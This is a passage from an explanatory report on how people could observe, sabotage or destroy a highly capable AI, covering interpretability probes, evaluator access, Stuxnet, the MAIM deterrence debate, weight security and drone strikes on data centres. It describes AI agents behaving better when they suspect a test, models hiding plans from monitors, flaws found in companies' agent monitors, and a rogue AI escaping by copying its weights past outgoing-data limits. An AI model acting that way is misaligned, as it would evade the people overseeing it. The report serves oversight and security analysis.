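Gurnee and colleagues call the collection of these concepts the J-space and found that Claude uses it for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. In an example from Anthropic, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Someone watching through the lens could see "France" even if the answer contained only the word "euro". When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and chatted normally, but it lost its more complex mental abilities.

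This is encouraging for an observer who suspects a plot, because planning is presumably one of the complex abilities. But most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space, and the lens finds only what the model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model can deliberately call up a concept and hold it in the J-space, so it has some control over what appears there. That control may not be enough to hide a plan, because holding a concept on request is easier than carrying out a plan while keeping it out of view.

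Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model with public weights. This suggests the method isn't specific to Claude, but also that it requires access to the weights. An outsider who can only send questions to a model can't use it.

### What outsiders get to see

Developers give outside testers very different amounts of access, and each kind can settle different questions.

| What the tester gets | What they can establish | What they can't settle |
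|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model can do a task, or has misbehaved at least once | Whether it held back, and why it acted as it did |
| Outputs and unedited written reasoning | The reasons the model wrote down, including remarks about being in a test | Reasoning that it didn't write down |
| Internal documents and interviews with staff | Whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence | Whether the evidence is complete |
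| Full weights | What the activations contain, and how altered copies behave | How the developer trained the model and uses it |
| Access like an employee's | How training, monitoring and internal use work in practice | Anything the developer still withholds |

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR the final version, a "railfree" version and access to the unedited chain of thought. All of this came through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model running on the company's computers. The company can record every request, so such a tester has little privacy. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post about the results.

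Documents can reveal problems that no amount of questioning the model would. For a review in 2025, METR received unredacted internal material from Anthropic, along with written answers and interviews with key employees. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim about the risks of automating AI research. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much about the level of risk.

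The fullest access before the autumn of 2026 came when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR says it had more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind.

A secret observer would do best with a model's full weights, because they could run it on private hardware without the model or its developer knowing. For the most capable models, an outsider would normally have to steal the weights, which the next section discusses. Even then, the thief would have a separate copy, without the current instructions, tools and task record of the one working inside the company.

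### What the embedded evaluators have delivered

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the idea as giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

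Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner within days. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, but that no standards exist yet for access or reporting. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing against such ties.

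METR's arrangement is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly.

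The companies did not offer such terms at first. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced four assessors. Apollo Research's task is the most relevant here. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether the company's models could secretly work against it, and whether the company would notice. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire,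 which specialises in reading models' internals, will monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception and manipulation.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access, but the pilots fall well short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that they have no access to the company's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's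 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of a team. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the promise.

The pilots were too new in November to have produced any reports. The most concrete findings come from shorter exercises, which METR lists on its website. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and found a number of others. All of them had good access, and it is hard to see how they could have found these vulnerabilities from the outputs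 alone.

### Copying, pausing and replaying

Whoever runs the hardware can do things to a model that no spy can do to a person. They can make a thousand copies and put each in a different situation. They can stop a copy mid-task and resume it a week later, and it won't detect the gap unless its input includes the date. They can also save its state just before a decision and make it decide again. The researchers who beat KataGo had a similar advantage when they practised against frozen copies of it.

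Replaying a decision partly addresses evaluation awareness, an agent's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A tester could take a saved task at the point where an agent has a chance to misbehave and prepare two versions, identical except that one contains an obvious sign of a test. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 40 of 1,000 runs without the sign and in 2 of 1,000 runs with it. This difference shows that the agent behaves better when it thinks somebody is watching. No copy of the agent remembers the other runs, so none can notice the experiment. The method works less well on an agent that already suspects that both versions are tests, because it will behave well in both and the tester will find no difference.

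Unlike a human spy, an owner can also interfere with the system's computation, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they cut Claude off from its J-space. In principle, a tester who could find the activations that represent "this is a test" could suppress them and see what changed.

Accurate replay requires a record of every random choice the model made and every input it received. This is manageable for a single conversation, but much harder for an agent that has used live websites or exchanged messages with hundreds of other agents.

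Observers may also have far too much to read. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI's agents after the July attack on the company Hugging Face. They had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote afterwards that the results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". People who use less reliable systems to watch a very productive one can have every record of what it did and still not know what happened.

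These advantages all depend on controlling the machines. If a copy of the model runs somewhere else, the people looking for it can observe only its network traffic and whatever it chooses to send them. The developer could still question and replay the original, which might show how the escaped copy tends to behave. But the original has none of the escaped copy's later experience and can't reveal where that copy has gone.

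## Can spies and saboteurs reach a guarded AI project?

Saboteurs have reached at least one heavily guarded machine system. A program called Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while engineers there looked for ordinary faults. Some strategists now expect governments to sabotage rival AI projects, but critics doubt that the damage would last.

### How Stuxnet got in

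A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run the motors and valves. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas, these controllers sit behind an air gap, but engineers usually program them from Windows computers. Stuxnet first arrived on a USB stick. It exploited flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, one to start itself from the stick and another to spread through the local network.

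Someone had to carry the USB stick that held Stuxnet past the guards, and that person may not have known what was on it. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Ralph Langner, a German security consultant who spent three years analysing the program. Langner says that experts had discussed insiders for many years without considering those who help an attacker unwittingly. Background checks screen for disloyalty, so a loyal contractor with an infected stick would have passed.

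*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes two attacks, one on the pressure inside the centrifuges and a later one on the speed of their rotors. According to *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues), the oldest known version of Stuxnet closed valves at the plant. Its developers were working on it by November 2005, and it was in circulation by November 2007. Later versions changed the speed of the motors.

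Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) write in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* that Stuxnet's final goal was to make the controllers work as the attacker intended and to hide the changes from the operator. During the pressure attack, operators in the control room saw normal readings that Stuxnet had recorded earlier.

The attackers also limited the damage. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes Langner's view that they could have solidified the gas and destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per infected controller. Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Instead, Stuxnet monitored the pressure closely and put extra stress on the rotors so they would break early, though not necessarily during an attack.

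Langner estimates, in the passage Schneier quotes, that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. To rehearse it, the attackers had to build a working set of centrifuges and run it with real uranium gas, which few saboteurs could afford.

### A thousand centrifuges, or 11%

The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that nobody would ever have discovered Stuxnet's pressure attack without the later, cruder version. The victims did not find it by studying their centrifuges. The early version spread only through infected project files for the controllers' programming software. The later ones spread more aggressively and reached computers far from Natanz, where antivirus researchers could study them.

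VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, published the first report on Stuxnet in the summer of 2010. It named one of the parts it found "Rootkit.TmpHider", presumably because the worm hid in temporary files, according to *The Stuxnet Worm and Options for Remediation*. Symantec began investigating on 13 July, according to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), a post announcing the company's full analysis. By then Stuxnet had been in circulation for at least 32 months.

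Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage the Stuxnet worm did. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* says that these machines often broke, but that more failed in a short time than expected, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, says that Stuxnet likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit.

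The two figures, 1,000 broken centrifuges and 11% of the total, are consistent if the plant had about 9,000. The attack looks less successful as a percentage, especially since Iran installed replacements and kept enriching uranium. But if Langner is right that the attackers wanted to wear the machines out without anyone learning why, neither figure measures their success well.

Stuxnet therefore met four of the needs of a covert operation, at great expense, but it did not prevent recovery. It was also used against human engineers who trusted their instruments.

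### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage rivals' AI projects, as Iran's enemies had sabotaged its nuclear site at Natanz. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

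The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. A state that controlled one could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If each side expects this, neither should risk a bid for dominance.

The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival was building. It could then secretly degrade training runs, attack openly over networks, or destroy data centres and their power supply. MIRI describes the top step as wider hostilities that threaten property unconnected with AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next.

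Under this scheme, a state must tell its rivals about the threat to deter them, but hidden sabotage works best on a victim who suspects nothing. The state could announce that it will ruin certain training runs without revealing its methods, but the developers would then investigate every odd failure as possible sabotage, which the engineers at Natanz had much less reason to do.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give reasons why AI projects are hard to protect. The most advanced projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most companies is "remarkably lax". Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would take time and money that its competitors would spend on better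 models.

Only the list's claim about lax security concerns covert operations. Satellites can see a large, hot building, which makes it a good missile target, but this doesn't help a saboteur secretly corrupt the model inside.

### Seeing a rival's progress in time

A saboteur who wants to stop a project just before it becomes dangerous has to know how far along it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the MAIM proposal emphasises things a rival can count, such as chips and data centres. Better algorithms may matter as much, but satellites can't photograph them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model after using far less infrastructure than American developers. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they had not expected it.

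Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model until it was too late. According to the commentary, spying to monitor a rival's progress is also hard to tell apart from spying to copy its work, so monitoring could raise tensions.

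Even a spy with full access might not learn how capable a project's AI is or could become, since the project's documents would show only what the developers believed, including their guesses. MIRI points out that developers can't predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a finished model can become more capable when people build better tools around it.

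Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast mutual sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but an AI project advances in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't convincingly threaten activities it can't see without those inspections.

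Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a clear danger sign, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. AI Frontiers raises the concern of a much faster change, citing Nick Bostrom's description of a takeoff that lasts "minutes, hours, or days", which would be too fast for any spy to report in time to stop it.

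Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague threats. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems keen to find out how destructive an attack would have to be. The comparison helps their case less than it first appears to, because everybody would notice if the power grid failed, but AI systems can take over research gradually, and only insiders could measure how much of it the systems were doing.

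The best reply from MAIM's defenders is that rivals in any AI race will misjudge each other, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. This may be a good defence of the policy, but it doesn't help the saboteur, who still has to decide when to act using poor information.

### How much would the developer lose?

Developers measure a model's performance continually while they train it, so MIRI expects them to notice interference long before training ends. They can then resume training from the last version they saved before the damage.

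An AI project's staff may not notice small acts of sabotage, because large training runs often fail anyway. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, or about one every three hours. A saboteur could hide a few extra failures among these, but they would do Meta little harm. Stuxnet's developers faced the same trade-off between doing more damage and staying hidden.

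As an invented example, if each successful operation delayed the developer by 20 days, four operations a year would cause a delay of 80 days, and a six-month delay would take nine or ten. A useful delay would therefore depend heavily on repeated success, which would become harder each time an operation was discovered. The software flaws that Stuxnet used, for example, lost most of their value once Microsoft had repaired them.

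A program that destroys hardware would also have to reach computers that may be of several types, in several places and under different owners, whereas Natanz was one plant with thousands of near-identical machines. MIRI expects that somebody would identify the attack and switch off the power before it reached most of the computers.

MIRI also has some evidence from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects. MIRI's writer had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped AI development, but said that the sample was small. The results also depend on what the organisers assumed about sabotage.

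A saboteur could instead try to destroy the owner's trust in the model. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the United States hesitate to use the model for military work. The poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that a crude backdoor needs only a few hundred documents. A bluff takes little effort and is hard to disprove, because testers can't try every possible trigger. But a state that made such claims too often would lose credibility, and the developer could train a new model on data it had checked more carefully.

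Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might not stop a determined rival. They argue it would still be useful, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Whether delay is enough depends on what the saboteur wants. A state six months behind might catch up during the delay, but a state that wants nobody ever to build superintelligence would have to keep sabotaging projects indefinitely.

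### Would the victim strike back?

Wildeford and Delaney think fear of retaliation might deter the saboteurs. A 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage. States would act before a rival finished its project, and developers would fear sabotage whether or not they could trace it. This addresses the complaint that a state might be unable to retaliate after an AI attack, but not the worry that the victim of sabotage will retaliate against the saboteur.

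Hiding the source of the sabotage lowers that risk only if the victim doesn't guess who did it. A company that loses a training run a week after a rival government's warning won't need much proof to blame that government. But if the sabotage looks like an accident, it can't signal rising discomfort, as steps on the ladder are supposed to.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises the case that he and two other RAND researchers make in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). By his account, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and each would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race itself and that agreed limits and inspections would reduce them.

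States attack data centres once they are at war. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was retaliating for a military campaign already under way, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether a government would start a war over an AI project.

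Delaney has tried to estimate the probability of each step in the argument, assuming an American lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The chance that China will cause such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down, is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. These are one analyst's judgements, and they cover missile strikes as well as covert sabotage.

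Mazarr would rather make such attacks pointless. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. MAIM, by contrast, needs AI projects to stay exposed, which makes them easier to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see hardening these projects as a drastic escalation.

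### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
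| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report advises companies to keep the weights on a few closely controlled systems and to give fewer people access to them. It also recommends programmes to detect disloyal insiders, and hardware that protects the weights while the model runs. RAND judged that level five was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

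The companies have not claimed to meet level five, the highest of RAND's security levels. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted protections that it said should stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, but it excluded sophisticated state attackers and the most capable insiders from that claim. In February 2026, when it explained a rewritten safety policy, it quoted RAND's view that level five was not currently possible. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for particular dangerous capabilities, up to level four, but no published audit shows whether the company meets those recommendations.

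Anthropic's measures in 2025 included a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, so a thief could do it over a weekend. At one megabit per second it takes about three months, during which somebody may notice the traffic. Such a limit works even if the thief has a valid password. It does not stop a saboteur, who can change the weights without taking any data out.

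It also does little to protect research ideas, which an employee can memorise and take to a new employer. A company that guarded its weights perfectly could still lose its lead this way.

Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that MAIM requires security strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other. On RAND's scale, that suggests level three and probably not level five. Delaney accordingly lists avoiding level five among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might recommend. Companies would find it difficult to limit their security in this way, because many protections against criminals, such as giving fewer people access, also hinder foreign spies.

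### Thefts, leaks and copied answers

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to prosecutors, he copied the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned it into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal account. He started in 2022 and continued for about a year.

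Google had given Ding access to the documents, so he didn't need an unknown software flaw to get them. While he was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at the office door so that he would appear to be at work, and this simple trick worked even though Google has some of the best security engineers in the world.

In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into one of its suppliers, the analytics company Mixpanel, and taken names, email addresses and other details of some customers who used OpenAI's programming interface. The attacker did not get into OpenAI's own systems, but the stolen details could help someone write convincing fraudulent emails.

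Other claims are still allegations. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking secrets about its Grok models before starting a job at OpenAI. Lawsuits give one side's account, and companies have commercial reasons to sue former employees.

The largest publicly described campaigns to copy AI models used distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, and did not involve breaking in. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can count accounts and requests in its own records, but its claim about who controlled the accounts rests on its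 own investigation, which outsiders can't fully check.

Distillation lets someone copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. It's a poor way to prepare an attack because the copy won't have all of the original's weaknesses. The researchers who attacked KataGo, by contrast, could practise on the actual program.

None of these cases shows a foreign government stealing the weights of a leading closed model, but this is weak evidence that no government has. We know about Ding because Google and the FBI caught him. A spy who copied the weights and left no trace would not be among the known cases. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

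### When AI systems stand guard

The defenders in these cases were people with ordinary security software. AI systems are starting to take over some of the defensive work, particularly searching for flaws that an intruder could use.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems to find and repair flaws in large programs without human help. In the final round, the systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

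Claude Mythos Preview went much further a few months later. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and they have to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it.

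A guarded AI project could do better than that because it controls its own machines and can install a repair the day it has one. Stuxnet depended on flaws in Windows that stayed open long enough to be useful. If an AI searched the project's software every night, a stockpile of secret flaws might become useless before attackers could use it. But attackers have AI systems too, and the models that broke into AISI's hardened test network did so even though no one had planted a flaw for them to find.

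Ding used permissions that Google had given him, so better software wouldn't have stopped him. An AI that read every access record might have caught him sooner, since few engineers have a good reason to paste a year's worth of internal documents into a notes program. People can't read millions of such records, and the engineers who would have to don't enjoy suspecting their colleagues. An AI has neither problem, but it may accuse innocent employees. If it checks 5,000 people a month and wrongly flags 1% of them, the security team has to investigate 50 false alarms every month, perhaps for years before finding a real spy.

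An AI guard is also a new target for attackers. Testers from METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a hostile insider might have access similar to theirs. If the guard is a copy of the model it protects, someone who poisons that model's training data may corrupt the guard as well.

Even a brilliant guard has to reason from its instrument readings. The engineers at Natanz were competent, but during the pressure attack their screens showed a plant running normally. A more capable system with only those screens would have seen the same thing. It might have compared the readings with something the attackers had not falsified, such as vibration or the electricity bill, in which case the attackers would have had to falsify those as well.

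## Could weapons destroy a highly capable AI?

A government with missiles or drones can attack a guarded AI project by blowing up the building, without needing an insider or an unknown software flaw. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all struck data centres in 2026 and permanently disabled some of them. But many of the services running there moved to computers elsewhere, and an AI with copies elsewhere could probably survive in a similar way.

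### Large buildings that can't move

Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that data centres are vulnerable because they are big, stay in one place and depend on several connected systems. The average data centre covers about 100,000 square feet. The Kaluga campus of the Russian internet company Yandex covers 1.4 million square feet and has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.

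Sites for advanced AI can be far larger. Developers planned a ten-square-mile campus in the United Arab Emirates with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, about 80 times Kaluga's. OpenAI was to take a fifth of it, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that the plans have stalled and that nobody had signed a lease by September 2026.

Cloud companies also build their data centres close together. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, explains that Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into 39 regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones", which can take over from one another if one fails. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. A fire or a power failure should affect only one zone, but a single wave of drones can reach all the zones in a region.

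The guards, fences and cameras that keep intruders out of data centres can't stop a missile. Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to the power distribution or cooling can shut down a data centre even if its servers are intact.

Data centre owners can make an attack harder. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article by Stokel-Walker, reports suggestions from Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute. Operators could shield generators and ventilation equipment, and hang nets or screens to make the site harder to observe from the air. They could also use radar and cameras to detect approaching drones, although aviation law usually forbids them to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission. Officials in the UAE have raised the possibility of underground data centres, which would cost even more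 than ordinary ones.

### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third facility, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* reports that more than 109 AWS services failed or slowed down in the UAE region.

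The attack disabled two of the UAE region's three zones, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). A customer who kept a spare copy in a second zone could therefore lose both. Several large banks had outages, as did Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app. Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, whereas Chan calls it localised and limited. Chan's description seems more accurate, because the failures Christian names were all in the Gulf.

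AWS advised its customers to move to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain did so before April, when disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline. The rest could then do very little. In September, the database company MongoDB still listed its customers' work in Bahrain as not operational, and its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) adds that customers could not move this work elsewhere or restore it from a backup there.

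AWS acknowledged on 15 September that it had permanently lost data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). It said that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026).

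Customers who had copies abroad, or made them in time, mostly kept working. Christian notes that national rules required some government agencies, banks and hospitals to keep their data inside the country. A rogue AI would have no such reason to stay, and it would probably decide to leave much sooner than a bank's technical staff would.

The strikes provide little direct evidence about attacks on advanced AI. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Nobody has reported that any of the damaged buildings held the only copy of a leading model.

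### Kyiv, Kaluga and Vladimir

In September 2026, Russia attacked commercial data centres in Kyiv one after another. *«Скорбная Data»*, from the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, follows the strikes site by site. The strikes began with BeMobile's data centre, which holds up to 400 server cabinets. Companies renting space there had temporary failures, then moved most of their services to backup sites. Strikes on 23 September left about 100,000 Kyiv households with connection problems. Two days later, the internet company Cosmonova permanently closed its data centre, which Russia had hit twice.

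The web-hosting company MiroHost also lost its Kyiv data centre on 23 September, but Stokel-Walker reports that only about one in 20 of its customers noticed any effect. MiroHost had limited the disruption by reserving computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack.

Ukraine struck back in October, hitting three Yandex data centres, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir, within four days. *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터* (윤, 2026) reports that the last of these attacks destroyed thousands of servers. People across Russia had trouble with email, payments and navigation. The security researcher Oleg Shakirov said that two of the three sites were still offline in mid-October and that nobody really knew how much damage the drones had done (quoted in mitk.am, *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի*, 2026).

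These strikes probably did more harm to AI development than those in the Gulf. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the three sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers. Yandex can copy its software to new machines if it can get them, but sanctions and high demand elsewhere make it hard for Russia to replace the supercomputers' American-designed Nvidia A100 chips.

Ukraine also hit a data centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A senior executive said the strike had not affected the bank's operations, which is plausible because the building was still under construction.

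After the first explosion, Yandex had good reason to expect more, but it still lost parts of the other two sites because it could not move them.

### Moving the weights

An AI can move to another site by copying its weights there. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, one terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy, and five terabytes take a little over an hour. If an AI could start sending out its weights as soon as the first site exploded, the attackers would have to hit every site almost at once, and three strikes in four days would be far too slow.

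Developers already limit outgoing data to guard against theft. A strict enough limit can make copying a model out of its data center take months, so the only copy would still be there when the missiles arrived, unless the model had found a way around the limit or its owner kept a backup elsewhere.

The surviving copy wouldn't need a large site either. Yandex's A100 chips hold at most 80 gigabytes each, so 13 of them can hold the weights of a one-terabyte model. Two servers with eight chips each would be enough, with some memory left over for running the model. Attackers who destroyed every large AI data centre would still leave many smaller sites where a copy could run.

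Strikes would still weaken the AI, which could run far fewer copies and would struggle to train a successor. Whether people could then deal with it depends on how many copies it had before. If strikes destroyed 90% of the hardware running the 300 million copies that Holden Karnofsky imagines, 30 million would be left. If the AI had started with a thousand copies, only a hundred would be left, and people would have a much better chance of dealing with them.

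### Nuclear explosions in space

Ordinary bombs destroy one site at a time. In his 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examines whether a nuclear warhead exploded high above the ground might disable many at once. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which drives sudden high voltages through wires and circuits below. The pulse has three parts. E1, the fastest and strongest, does the most harm to electronics. E2 has effects similar to those of lightning, and E3 is slower and can wreck a power grid.

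E1 can reach about 50,000 volts per metre at the ground. For a short piece of metal, the voltage is roughly the field strength multiplied by the length, so an antenna one centimetre long picks up

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts.

That may be enough to ruin the small components connected to it. Devices on long cables pick up more and are at greater risk. A bigger bomb hardly helps, because the field strength levels off above a certain size.

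Buildings weaken the pulse. Engineers measure shielding in decibels, as 20 × log₁₀(field outside / field inside). A building with metal siding and no windows provides about 20 decibels, so the field inside is a tenth as strong, and the same antenna would pick up only about 50 volts. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded because of their materials and design. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, but it is hard to predict how well this would work against a pulse.

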